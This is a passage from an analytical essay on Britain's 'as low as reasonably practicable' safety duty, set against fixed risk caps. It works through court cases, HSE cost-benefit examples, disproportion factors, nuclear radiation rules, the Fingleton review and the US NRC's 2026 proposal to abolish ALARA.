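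The employer usually has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided this in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons* for a similar duty in the Factories Act 1961, and HSE presumes under the 1974 Act that a dutyholder will adopt a measure unless it can show gross disproportion. An inspector enforcing only a cap has to find that the risk is above the limit, whereas under the duty the company has to explain why it stopped reducing the risk where it did. In the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), Lord Dyson accepted that the burden of proof was unlikely to decide many cases. I expect it matters more when a company and an inspector are negotiating.

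Employers sometimes win, as in Marshall v Gotham (1954). An unusual fault in the rock, which nobody could have detected, caused a roof fall that killed a miner. The owner could have propped every roof in the mine, but the House of Lords held that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Reid pointed out that the danger was very rare and that the props would have been expensive and far from fully effective, and might have given the miners a false sense of security. Lord Keith did not think comparing the risk with the sacrifice was enough to settle such cases.

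### A noise limit that became a target

The Baker case concerned knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire. A 1972 government code advised employers to keep noise at or below 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, but warned that this limit might not protect everyone and that lower levels were desirable. Mrs Baker worked for 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels, lost a little of her hearing, and sued under the Factories Act duty to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

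In 1982 Pretty Polly, another of the employers, had a table that put the risk of hearing damage after 40 years of exposure at 21% for 90 decibels, 10% for 85 and zero for 80. Ear protectors would have helped, and the trial judge found no evidence that cost or difficulty was ever a valid reason for not offering them below 90 decibels.

But nearly everyone used the limit as their standard. A factory inspector measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly in 1975 and recommended nothing. An acoustic engineer testified that until the late 1980s he always advised employers that the relevant level was 90. He agreed that this advice was about how to comply with the code, not how to avoid a foreseeable risk to the workforce.

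The employers stopped reducing noise once they had met the limit, despite a legal duty to go further, much like the engineering team that stops looking for safer designs at that point. They had little to gain from the extra noise, so this was not really risk-filling.

The UK Supreme Court found for the employers by three to two. The majority held that a court should judge safety by the standards of the time, and that the code had set those standards for an ordinary employer. Lord Dyson reasoned that an official body's view that a level of risk is acceptable is likely to be good evidence that an employer can reasonably disregard that risk. Lord Kerr, dissenting, thought that employers who relied on the code should also have noticed its warning about lower levels. I find his argument more persuasive, because the majority's approach treats an official limit as evidence that the duty ends there.

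Two of the employers understood the risk by 1983, and the court held that they should have acted on it from the beginning of 1985, while an ordinary employer had until 1990. O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, complains that this treats an employer who investigates more harshly than one who does nothing. He represented Mrs Baker, so he is hardly neutral, but a firm that wanted to avoid being sued would have done better not to learn of the risk.

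The judgment also left some doubt about whether the disproportion must be gross. The Court of Appeal had said that there must be at least a "substantial disproportion" before an employer could refuse a precaution. Lord Mance called this an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that required the employer only to do what was reasonably practicable. O'Leary concludes that, for the majority, the disproportion need not be gross.

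I think that reads too much into Lord Mance's remark. He had already decided that the workplace was safe, so the result did not depend on it. Lord Dyson expressly adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark itself, and Lord Saville simply agreed with both of them. HSE still uses gross disproportion, and there are now plans to define it in statute.

### From a list of measures to a decision

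A company that wants to show it has met the duty needs a list of what it could have done. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in design* recommends that the company start with the safest practicable option and consider the next safest only if it can show that the first is not reasonably practicable. A profit-maximiser under a cap would instead start with the most profitable option and stop at the first one that met the limit.

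HSE prefers removing a hazard to controlling it, and prefers controlling it to giving workers protective equipment. Companies have no general duty to record every option they reject, but HSE finds it hard to see how a company could make its case without referring to those options.

The company must then adopt relevant good practice. For most decisions, this is enough. Whoever set the standard has already weighed the costs and risks, so the company doesn't usually have to repeat the calculation. If it wants to do something different, it has to show that its alternative works at least as well. HSE also expects a new plant to be no riskier than the best existing plants of its kind.

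HSE warns inspectors that a practice may fall short of the duty even if everyone in the industry follows it, a stricter view than the one that prevailed in Baker. But a few companies' unusually high standards don't bind the rest until HSE has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice.

For a new or complicated hazard, good practice may not exist or may cover only part of the risk. The company then has to ask what more it could do. Common sense is often enough to decide. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Harder cases may need a cost-benefit analysis. UKOPA (2006), the pipeline operators' association, noted in slides from a meeting that novel situations usually need quantitative analysis.

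If several measures pass this test, the company must adopt the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk. Suppose one shutdown system costs £100,000 and would cut a plant's risk from 9 in 100,000 a year to 5, while another costs £300,000 and would cut it to 2. The plant is already below the upper line of 1 in 10,000, so a cap alone would not require the company to buy either system. Under the duty, it must buy the £300,000 system unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, and it can't choose the other one merely because it is cheaper.

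HSE tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation, which can produce odd results. Suppose a plant's present risk amounts to £1 million a year of expected harm. System X costs £1 million a year and removes 90% of the harm, and system Y costs £5 million a year and removes 95%. On HSE's comparison, Y costs about 5 times as much as the harm it prevents. If a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at 10 times the harm prevented, Y passes, and the company must choose it because it is safer. But choosing Y over X means spending an extra £4 million a year to prevent an extra £50,000 of harm, a ratio of 80. HSE's design guidance recommends looking for sudden jumps in cost or risk between one option and the next, which should help an inspector notice such a case.

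### HSE's arithmetic

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. Its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

For the deaths, HSE multiplies the number of people by the value of preventing one death, the yearly probability and the number of years:

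20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684.

It does the same for the injuries, using its values from 2003.

| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

Under plain cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend up to £9,283. The duty requires it to multiply the benefit by a disproportion factor, k. HSE says that a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor.

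The sum is small for an explosion that would hurt 360 people. The harm comes to about £37 million at HSE's values, but the explosion has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening during the plant's life.

The company can't treat £93,000 as an exact boundary either. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. A £200,000 measure would cost about 22 times its estimated benefit, only about twice what a factor of 10 allows. Unless the company had already used cautious inputs, HSE would not regard this as compelling evidence against the measure, but the company would have a better argument if the measure cost £300,000.

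Discounting, which the example leaves out, would slightly favour safety. HSE lets companies discount future safety benefits by up to 1.5% a year and expects them to discount future costs by at least 3.5%. At those rates, £1,000 a year of benefits for 25 years is worth about £20,700 today, while the same amount of costs over the same period is worth about £16,500.

Pipeline operators still use this method. In January 2026, their association, UKOPA, updated the value of preventing a fatality and the worked examples in its guide, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP*. HSE says a company can't make its case with cost-benefit analysis alone, or use it to avoid good practice or to justify a risk above the upper line.

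The duty lasts as long as the plant runs, but what it requires can increase or decrease over that time. If a new £50,000 device could eliminate the explosion risk in HSE's example, the company would have to install it at the start of the plant's life. With five years left, the expected benefit would be only about £1,900, or £19,000 after multiplying by 10, and the company would not have to install it. This is partly why an old plant can lawfully be riskier than a new one. It also gives a company a reason to put off its reviews, although it would be breaking the law in the meantime.

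### Choosing the disproportion factor

HSE has no formula for k. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987. These were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE has since withdrawn, gave major-hazard inspectors a similar scale, with k at least 1, and possibly 2, close to the lower line and at least 10 at the upper line.

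The choice of k can decide which design the company may build. If an explosion at the chemical plant would do £5 billion of damage, choosing design B over design A costs 2.5 times as much as the harm it prevents. The company could therefore build A if k were 2 but would have to build B if k were 3. Design A's risk is just below the upper line, so k would be close to 10 on the withdrawn scale. The company could then justify A only if an explosion would do less than about £1.25 billion of damage.

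Courts have never ruled on whether k should rise with the risk. HSE infers that it should from Tucker's remark in Edwards. HSE adds that giving safety extra weight helps to compensate for errors in the estimates, which matter more when the risk is high.

### The duty in the operator's example

The operator in the earlier example faced a cap ε of 1 in 10,000 a year and a benefit of V(p) = 200√(p/ε), in £ million a year. (All these figures are invented.)

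Now suppose that the operator also has the duty, and that benefit lost by running more safely counts as part of the sacrifice. Reducing the probability of catastrophe by a small amount costs V′(p) per unit of probability and saves L, the cost of a catastrophe. The operator must make the reduction as long as V′(p) is no more than kL. V′(p) grows as p falls, because each further reduction gives up more benefit than the one before. The operator can therefore stop when

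V′(p) = kL.

If a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion and k is 1, this happens at a probability of 1 in a million, which is also what an operator would choose if it counted the full loss. If k is 10, it happens at 1 in 100 million. At that probability, the benefit is £2 million a year and the expected loss is £0.1 million, so the net gain is £1.9 million, compared with £10 million when k is 1.

| Cost of a catastrophe | k | Where the operator can stop | Net gain there (£ million a year) | Net gain at the cap (£ million a year) |
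|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 billion | 1 | The cap, 1 in 10,000 | 190 | 190 |
| £100 billion | 10 | The cap, 1 in 10,000 | 190 | 190 |
| £1 trillion | 1 | The cap, 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| £1 trillion | 10 | 1 in a million | 19 | 100 |
| £10 trillion | 1 | 1 in a million | 10 | −800 |
| £10 trillion | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1.9 | −800 |

When a catastrophe would cost £100 billion, the duty does not require the operator to reduce risk below the cap, even with a factor of 10. The first small step below the cap would cost the operator £1 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in probability, and would save £100,000 of expected loss. The cost is 10 times the saving, and this ratio is higher for every later step.

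The duty therefore requires the operator to reduce risk below the cap only if kL is greater than V′(ε), the shadow price of the cap, which is £1 trillion here. This means k must be above 0.1 for a £10 trillion catastrophe and above 10 for a £100 billion one.

An operator that stayed at the cap in the £100 billion case could therefore have done the required comparison and passed. If k were 20, the operator would have to reduce the risk to 2.5 in 100,000, and the net gain would fall from £190 million to £97.5 million.

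The condition also depends on how profitable risk is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £150 billion and k is 10, so kL is £1.5 trillion and the duty has some effect. If a new process doubled the benefit at every level of risk, the shadow price would rise to £2 trillion, above kL, and the operator could go back to the cap. The duty is therefore weakest when the operator has most to gain from taking risks.

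A factor of 10 reduces the net gain by £8.1 million a year in the £10 trillion case, but it protects people if the estimate of L is too low. Suppose everyone believes that a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion when it would really cost £100 trillion. With k at 1, the operator stops at 1 in a million, and the true net result is a loss of £80 million a year. With k at 10, the operator stops at 1 in 100 million, and the result is a net gain of £1 million a year. If the estimate is either right or ten times too low, the higher factor does better on average when the chance of the error is more than 1 in 11.

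Letting k fall with the risk, as HSE suggests, would avoid some of the waste. If k fell from 10 at the cap to 1 at a probability of 1 in a million, the operator facing a £10 trillion catastrophe could stop at 1 in a million and keep the £10 million net gain. But the lower k would give less protection against an estimate that was too low.

All these stopping points assume that the operator compares each small reduction with the level of risk just before it. HSE tells inspectors to compare every option with the present situation instead, and an operator that did so might have to shut down. If a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion, closing a plant that runs at the cap gives up £200 million a year and saves £1,000 million of expected loss. Closure therefore passes the test with any reasonable k, and it leaves the least risk of any option.

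HSE does not go that far. It accepts that it can't reject a design if the "very essence or ethos of the business" depends on it, although it expects such cases to be rare. The company would still have to reduce the design's risks as far as reasonably practicable.

### Whether lost output counts as a sacrifice

HSE's guidance supports counting at least some lost benefit. A company can include productivity losses that result directly from a safety measure, such as when a new guard makes a machine less efficient. It can also include continuing losses if the measure slows production.

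When safety work only delays a company's sales, HSE doesn't let the company count the full value of the delayed output as a cost. If an oil platform stops for safety work, for example, the oil stays in the field, so the company can count only interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs. A company also can't argue that it is too poor to pay, because HSE wants the same standard for every firm.

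HSE's design guidance treats how a plant operates, including its safe operating limits, as part of the design. An operator would therefore have to consider running its process more slowly, and could probably count the lost output as a cost. The stopping rule V′(p) = kL fits this case fairly well.

It fits less well when other people share the benefit. HSE counts safety gains to workers, neighbours and the wider community, but only the dutyholder's own costs. Suppose half of the £200 million went to the operator's customers. The operator could then count only half of the benefit it gave up, which has the same effect as doubling k. With a £10 trillion catastrophe and k equal to 1, it would have to reduce the risk to 1 in 4 million instead of 1 in a million, and the total net gain would fall from £10 million to £7.5 million.

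It is also less clear how the duty applies to a company that could reduce risk by building a smaller plant, or none. HSE's examples of costs, such as installation, maintenance and slower production, concern measures at a plant. They don't include the profit a company forgoes by not building a plant.

If lost output did not count as a cost at all, but the operator still had to consider running at a smaller scale, each reduction would appear to be free. The operator would have to keep shrinking until it closed or HSE accepted that the essence of the business was at stake.

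A court could avoid this by deciding that scale is the company's own choice and that the duty covers only safeguards such as valves and alarms. But then the operator could use better safeguards to expand. Suppose it had to install equipment that cut its risk to a tenth at any given scale. Doubling the scale quadruples the risk in this example, so the operator could grow to about 3.2 times its old size before reaching the cap again. Leaving aside the price of the equipment, its benefit would rise to £632 million a year. With a £10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would still be £1,000 million a year, leaving a net loss of £368 million.

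Counting lost output avoids both problems and makes growth in the number of plants less worrying. If a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion, ten plants at the cap had a combined net loss of about £8 billion a year. Under the duty with k at 1, each would run at a risk of 1 in a million, and together they would produce a net gain of £100 million with a total risk of about 1 in 100,000. The total risk would still grow with every new plant, because each company compares only its own costs with the risk that its own plant adds.

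## What the duty has done in radiation protection and nuclear safety

Radiation protection probably has the longest record of combining a numerical limit with a duty to stay well below it. In 1959 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommended that doses be "as low as practicable". According to *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026, the phrase later became "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and the ICRP now calls the process optimisation. British nuclear inspectors regard ALARA as broadly equivalent to ALARP.

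*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) lists the ICRP's three principles. Justification means nobody should start an activity that exposes people to radiation unless it does more good than harm. Optimisation means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. Limitation means no one's dose may exceed a set limit.

If a valve fails in a radioactive room at a power station, for example, the operator first has to ask whether the repair is worth doing. It then has to consider whether to put up a lead screen or wait a week for the radiation to fall. However useful the repair is, the operator can't send in a welder who would exceed the annual dose limit.

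The duty to go below the limit depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that each extra unit of radiation dose adds the same risk of cancer, however small the total dose. Some other injuries, such as skin burns, occur only above a certain dose, so a limit set safely below that dose prevents them, and going lower has no further benefit. If cancer also had a threshold, a limit alone could be enough to prevent the cancers that radiation causes.

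The United States and Britain both limit the public's dose to 1 millisievert a year, but American workers may receive 50, compared with 20 in Britain, because the NRC did not follow the ICRP when the ICRP lowered its recommendation to an average of 20. At the rate used earlier, 5 percentage points of risk per sievert, each year of work at 50 millisieverts would add 1 in 400 to a worker's chance of dying from cancer. That is two and a half times HSE's upper line for workers, so Americans have had more reason to rely on the duty.

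### How far below the limits people stay

American workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the dose the law allows, according to the NRC. It also cites Environmental Protection Agency studies of radioactive air emissions from 412 facilities. Most exposed people nearby to less than 0.01 millisieverts a year. A few approached the 0.1 millisieverts that the NRC allows from such emissions, and none exceeded it. Since 1991 employers have had a procedure for exceeding the annual worker limit in exceptional circumstances, but none has used it.

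Doses have also fallen. When British nuclear inspectors revised their principles in 2006, they lowered their dose targets because average doses in the industry had declined, even though their estimates of the risk from radiation had hardly changed.

So employers have not used up the doses the limits allow. The NRC attributes this mostly to ALARA, which it nevertheless wants to abolish. But several other things would also have kept doses down.

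One is that employers measure workers' doses, so they would soon discover a breach. Some set their own lower limits to leave a margin, much as the paper mills did. American employers must also monitor workers individually once they expect doses above a tenth of the limit, which gives them a reason to stay under that level.

A power station also gains less from extra radiation exposure than a fishing boat gains from extra fish. Accepting higher doses saves the operator money on shielding and working time, but it doesn't make the reactor generate more electricity. The benefit of more risk may therefore level off well before the limit.

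American companies also differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and the NRC reports that they generally spend well above its recommended figure. The duty did not require all of that spending if judged by the NRC's figure. Companies may have spent more because they feared that an inspector would disagree about what was reasonable, or because they cared about their reputations.

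Low individual doses can also make the record look better than it is. When a job would take one worker over the limit, the employer may split it among several people. Under the linear model, the expected number of cancers is the same whether ten workers receive 5 millisieverts each or one worker receives 50. The total dose may even rise if each additional worker is exposed while finding the right pipe.

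The record therefore shows that doses can stay low for decades under a lenient limit, but not how much the duty contributed. A researcher could estimate that by comparing similar workplaces with the same limits, only some of which had the duty. Such comparisons have been hard to make because so many countries adopted both the limits and the duty.

### When the lower line became a target

In Britain the main complaint is that the duty has pushed doses too low. In November 2025 the Prime Minister's taskforce on nuclear regulation, led by the economist John Fingleton, said that ALARP sometimes works like a ratchet. It said companies and inspectors had concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable".

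His main example is the lower line for people living near a nuclear site. That line is 0.02 millisieverts a year, which comes from converting a 1 in a million risk of death into a dose.

| Source or standard | Dose (millisieverts) |
|---|---|
| Lower line off the site, per year | 0.02 |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 |
| Typical planning levels for the public in Canada and Japan, per year | 0.1 to 0.3 |
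| British legal limit for the public, per year | 1 |
| Average for a person in Britain from all sources, per year | 2.7 |
| Average in Cornwall, where there is more natural radon gas, per year | 8.3 |

The comparison with natural radiation is less decisive than it looks, because under the linear model an extra 0.02 millisieverts adds the same risk in Cornwall as in London, and people may reasonably object more to a dose from a company than to one from the ground. But HSE also justified its 1 in a million line by comparing it with risks people already accept, so Fingleton can reasonably do the same. The foreign planning levels are better evidence, since they apply to the same industry and are 5 to 15 times higher.

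Defenders of the system point out that the lower line only guides inspectors and binds nobody. Fingleton replies that the inspectors' principles describe these levels, then called Basic Safety Objectives, as reflecting "modern standards and expectations". Companies and inspectors therefore treated them as objectives. ONR partly accepted this when it renamed the levels in its 2026 draft.

The 2006 revision shows how the ratchet works. Companies reduced doses, inspectors lowered the target to match, and designers of the next plant then had to aim for the lower figure. The same thing can happen with good practice if inspectors take the newest plant as the standard for the one after it. Some of this tightening is intended, because a safety measure that becomes cheaper should become compulsory. It becomes a problem when an inspector assumes that a measure is reasonable for everyone because one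 company once adopted it. A company that expects this also has a reason to do no more than required, since it will have to match its own performance at the next plant.

Fingleton's two clearest cases concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. The design put the pool for used fuel on the operating deck, as is normal for reactors of this type. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm limit on lifts at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. They suggested alternatives such as dual lifting systems and ramps. One ramp would have needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the challenge had taken a lot of time and money.

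In the other case, the company added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area. Fingleton calls the change expensive and says it reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If he means the limit for the public, the filters reduced the neighbours' dose by at most 0.0001 millisieverts a year, which corresponds to a risk of 5 in a billion.

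The method in HSE's worked example gives a rough value for this benefit. Even if 100,000 people had received the full benefit for 60 years, the filters would have prevented 0.03 deaths. At the value HSE used for preventing a death, that is worth about £40,000, or £400,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. This calculation leaves out radioactive material the filters might trap in an accident. But based on normal operation alone, a company could probably have refused them under the existing duty.

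Fingleton found that most ALARP arguments were qualitative and that few companies compared the costs of safety measures with the risks they would remove. It was often easier to add another safeguard than to persuade an inspector that it was unnecessary. New companies feared that arguing would damage their reputation, and much of the industry was close to a monopoly, with weak financial reasons to keep costs down. Unlike the profit-maximising plant company, such an operator has little reason to stop adding safeguards if it can pass the cost on to customers or taxpayers.

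A company can argue for a more proportionate approach to safety. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did so for earthquake protection at a new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

Outsiders can't easily check these cases, because Fingleton did not reference the supporting evidence, to protect the people who spoke to him. Both boiling-water-reactor cases involve the same design, and in the first the inspectors eventually made the right decision. The cases are good evidence that the ratchet exists, but they don't show how much it adds to the price of a power station.

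### Treating low risks as low enough

To stop the ratchet, Fingleton proposed that the government direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the "broadly acceptable" level as ALARP, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to.

The duty now continues below the lower line, so Fingleton's proposal would turn the line into a second, stricter cap. For example, a plant might give each of its 10,000 neighbours 0.09 millisieverts a year, just under the line of 0.1 that ONR has proposed. A filter costing £20,000 a year would cut this to 0.01. (These figures are invented, apart from ONR's.) The filter would prevent 0.04 deaths a year, worth about £53,000 at HSE's value for preventing a death, so the duty would require it even without a disproportion factor. Under the proposal, the company could leave it out unless the regulator found a strong reason to object. A company that already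 had the filter might try to remove it and let the dose rise back towards the line.

A dose of 0.1 millisieverts carries only a twentieth of the risk allowed by HSE's upper line, so the neighbours would still be much better protected than that line requires. At risks this low, many further measures will cost far more than they are worth, and a designer who knows where to stop can save years of argument. If nearly every measure below this dose would fail the cost test anyway, a second cap gives up very little safety. It gives up the most where cheap measures remain or where a small risk falls on very many people.

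The effect would depend largely on what counted as a strong and compelling reason. If the regulator only had to show that the filter was cheap and worked, the duty would still apply to the measures that matter most. If the regulator had to show some unusual danger, the company could ignore the filter. Either way, the regulator would have to justify going further, whereas today the company has to justify stopping. Fingleton considered a fixed "safe harbour", a level at which risk would automatically count as ALARP, but preferred a presumption that regulators could override.

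Under the proposal, companies would also have more reason to lobby for a higher line, because raising it would change what they have to do. Today, raising it mainly changes where inspectors spend their time.

### Where the British reforms stand

The UK government responded in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). Ministers had already accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle, and they agreed that 0.02 millisieverts was overly conservative, but they refused to reopen the linear model, the legal dose limits or HSE's general framework. Yet the figure follows directly from the linear model and the 1 in a million line, so anyone who wants a higher one has to define "broadly acceptable" differently for nuclear sites or stop deriving the target this way.

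The government gave this job to the expert panel, which was due to report by June 2026. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings in July. The government did not immediately issue the direction Fingleton wanted. It expected the panel's work to clarify what companies must do about risks below the lower line, and promised to act further if that did not achieve what he intended.

The government also promised to define gross disproportion in legislation, with a consultation by summer 2026 and final changes by the end of that year. Fingleton reports that in practice the nuclear industry uses a factor of 10 at the upper line and 1 at the lower. He thinks the case law is inconsistent and notes that other countries don't use the concept. The government says any option it adopts will maintain the present level of protection, but a lower factor might not. In the earlier example with a £1 trillion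 catastrophe, cutting the factor from 10 to 1 would let the operator raise the risk back up to the cap.

Fingleton wanted the definitions of tolerable risk and gross disproportion, and the revised guidance, by June 2026. The government scheduled the guidance for December and allowed until the end of 2027 for some of the other legislation.

Another planned law would let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions. Fingleton estimates that one Hinkley Point C reactor could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Inspectors currently can't count those avoided emissions when they ask for a change that delays a reactor. HSE's method counts safety gains to everyone but only the company's own costs, so there is a good argument for counting wider losses too. But almost any single safety measure will look small beside national security,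 so ONR would need to count only the losses that the measure causes.

### An American proposal to drop the duty

The United States may provide a more direct test of what the duty does. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear model, and to consider relying on fixed limits. In the Federal Register of 15 July, the NRC (2026) proposed removing ALARA from its regulations while keeping the general dose limits.

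Five years earlier, the NRC had rejected petitions to abolish ALARA. It said then that companies had to take reasonable measures but did not have to reduce doses to the absolute minimum. It now argues that the test of reasonableness has gradually fallen out of use, so companies adopt any available means of reducing doses, whether or not it is worth the cost.

The NRC considered using limits alone but decided that the science did not support doing so. It found no accepted threshold below which radiation is harmless, and cited an analysis suggesting that any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. It therefore kept the linear model and proposed a "graded approach", under which companies must take more precautions as doses rise. For example, a company has to train workers who may receive more than 1 millisievert a year and monitor those who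 may receive more than 5.

Draft guidance would also let companies reject a measure that cost more than $520 for each millisievert it spared one person. (The NRC gives the figure as $5,200 per rem, which equals 10 millisieverts.) At the usual risk estimate, this implies spending up to about $10 million to prevent one death. That is several times the value in HSE's example, so the American test, which has no disproportion factor, could be about as strict as the British test with a low factor.

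But the test is only one acceptable method, and for the public it would begin at 0.25 millisieverts a year, which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 80,000 a year. A company that expected to give its neighbours a lower dose would not have to analyse further reductions. This resembles Fingleton's presumption, but the threshold is more than twelve times as high as Britain's 0.02 millisieverts.

The purpose of staying below the limit would change too. The NRC says that reducing public doses below the limit isn't necessary in itself to protect health, and that its purpose is to make sure nobody exceeds the limit. That would give companies a reason to keep a safety margin, as the paper mills did, but no reason to go further once the margin was wide enough. The NRC's position is also hard to reconcile with its decision to keep a model in which lower doses mean fewer cancers.

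A new rule for workers is the clearest invitation to use up the allowance. An employer could take the total dose a worker was allowed over five years, subtract what she received, and use some of the difference to exceed the annual limit. Someone who had received 2 millisieverts in each of the previous four years could then receive 100 this year, which would add about 1 in 200 to her risk of fatal cancer. The NRC refers to "unused retrospective dose that could be safely used". Under ALARA, a low dose in an earlier year was simply a success, but under this rule it would also let the employer expose her to more radiation later.

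### Arguments over the proposal

Supporters mostly complain that ALARA is vague. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Texas Public Radio (*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026) that the original idea was fair, but people disagree about what is reasonable and companies had to take ever stricter measures. NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to a road with a 55 mph limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, which would leave drivers unsure whether to go 50 or 25.

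The comparison is weaker than Nieh suggests, because traffic laws commonly require people to drive below the limit in fog or on ice. His complaint is stronger when applied to a reactor designer, who must decide how thick to make the shielding years before an inspector gives an opinion. A published price per millisievert would help that designer a great deal. But the NRC could publish a price and keep the duty, so vagueness is a better reason to define "reasonable" than to drop the duty.

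In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, welcomed the NRC's decision to keep the linear model but said he expects companies to save money by letting workers and the public receive more radiation. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which also wants the US to lead in nuclear energy, supported keeping the model too but had concerns about other parts of the rule. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* cites an Idaho National Laboratory report that went further than the NRC, recommending higher dose limits as well as an end to ALARA.

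McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, asked the NRC whether risk-filling could occur, with doses rising closer to the limits. The NRC replied that the limits are well below levels associated with health effects, and that it was relying on its remaining standards and on industry practice. The claim about health effects is hard to reconcile with the NRC's own finding that there is no established threshold. Relying on the remaining standards and industry practice may be justified for existing power stations, which have already paid for their shielding and can keep their current programmes.

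The savings the NRC could quantify are surprisingly small, about $10.5 million a year for industry and regulators together. At $520 per millisievert, an increase in dose of about 20,000 millisieverts a year, summed over everyone exposed, would cancel them out. That increase corresponds to roughly one extra fatal cancer a year. The NRC also expects benefits it couldn't quantify, and faster reactor construction might be worth far more than $10.5 million, so the case for the change depends largely on new reactors.

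### What a rise in doses would mean

Public comment closed on 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect early in 2027. If it does, researchers could compare American doses before and after the change, and compare them with doses in countries that keep ALARA. The US Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, so doses at its sites might give an earlier indication of the effect.

The effect of losing the duty on emissions will be hard to isolate, because the NRC also plans to raise its constraint on emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 millisieverts a year and to let companies apply for public dose limits above 1 millisievert case by case. Companies could also choose newer methods of calculating doses, which might change the reported figures even if nothing had changed at the plant. They would also send the NRC less information, since a company with emissions below 0.25 millisieverts would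 only have to keep its records for inspectors.

New reactors should give the best evidence on risk-filling, because their designers can still decide how much shielding to install. If designers were using up an allowance, public doses should cluster just below 0.25 millisieverts, and designers should be rejecting measures that cost much less than $520 per millisievert. Doses should instead vary with the cost of reducing them if designers were weighing costs against risks, and cheap measures should still be adopted. Higher doses alone would not establish risk-filling, because designers might only be leaving out shielding that was never worth its price.

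## Whether the duty can work for catastrophes, and what could be used instead

The American regulator could propose a price of $520 for each millisievert avoided because companies can measure radiation doses and estimate the harm those doses do. Applying the "reasonably practicable" duty to a catastrophe requires putting a price on the catastrophe. This is awkward because many people adopt a probability cap to avoid naming that price.

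The price matters a great deal in the operator's example. (All its figures are invented.) The operator can stop reducing risk when V′(p) = kL, and its benefit grows with the square root of p, so the stopping point is

p = (10,000/kL)²,

with L, the cost of a catastrophe, in £ million. Suppose k is 1, and one expert puts L at £100 billion while another puts it at £10 trillion. They disagree about the cost by a factor of 100 and about the stopping point by a factor of 10,000, since one would stop at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in a million. The cap of 1 in 10,000 rules out the higher figure but still leaves them a factor of 100 apart.

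The square in the formula comes from the shape of the benefit curve. If benefit grew with the fourth root of p, the same dispute would move the stopping point by a factor of about 460.

Real disputes about cost can be this large. *Prevention, precaution and resilience* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2021) compared the total cost of several accidents with the value of the lives lost, at 3 million euros or dollars per life.

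| Accident | Deaths | Total cost | Value of the lives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enschede fireworks explosion, 2000 | 22 | €500 million | €66 million | 8 |
| Piper Alpha oil platform, 1988 | 167 | $6.8 billion | $501 million | 14 |
| Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–2019 | 346 | $18 billion | $1 billion | 17 |
| Deepwater Horizon oil rig, 2010 | 11 | $65 billion | $33 million | 2,000 |

HSE's worked example of a chemical explosion counted only deaths and injuries, though HSE tells companies to include all the benefits of a safety measure. On the operator's benefit curve, someone who counted only the lives lost on Deepwater Horizon could stop reducing the risk at a level almost 4 million times as high as someone who counted all the losses.

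A fixed cap doesn't avoid putting a price on safety either. Dutch law limits the yearly risk of death at a given spot to 1 in a million for industrial plants, but to 1 in 100,000 for floods and for earthquakes caused by gas extraction. Ale, Hartford and Slater attribute this difference to "available budgets" in *Living with legacy risk*. Meeting the industrial limit in the Groningen gas field would have meant demolishing and rebuilding houses, so the government used the flood limit there. It weighed cost against safety when it chose the cap, and a government that refuses to price a catastrophe is likely to do the same.

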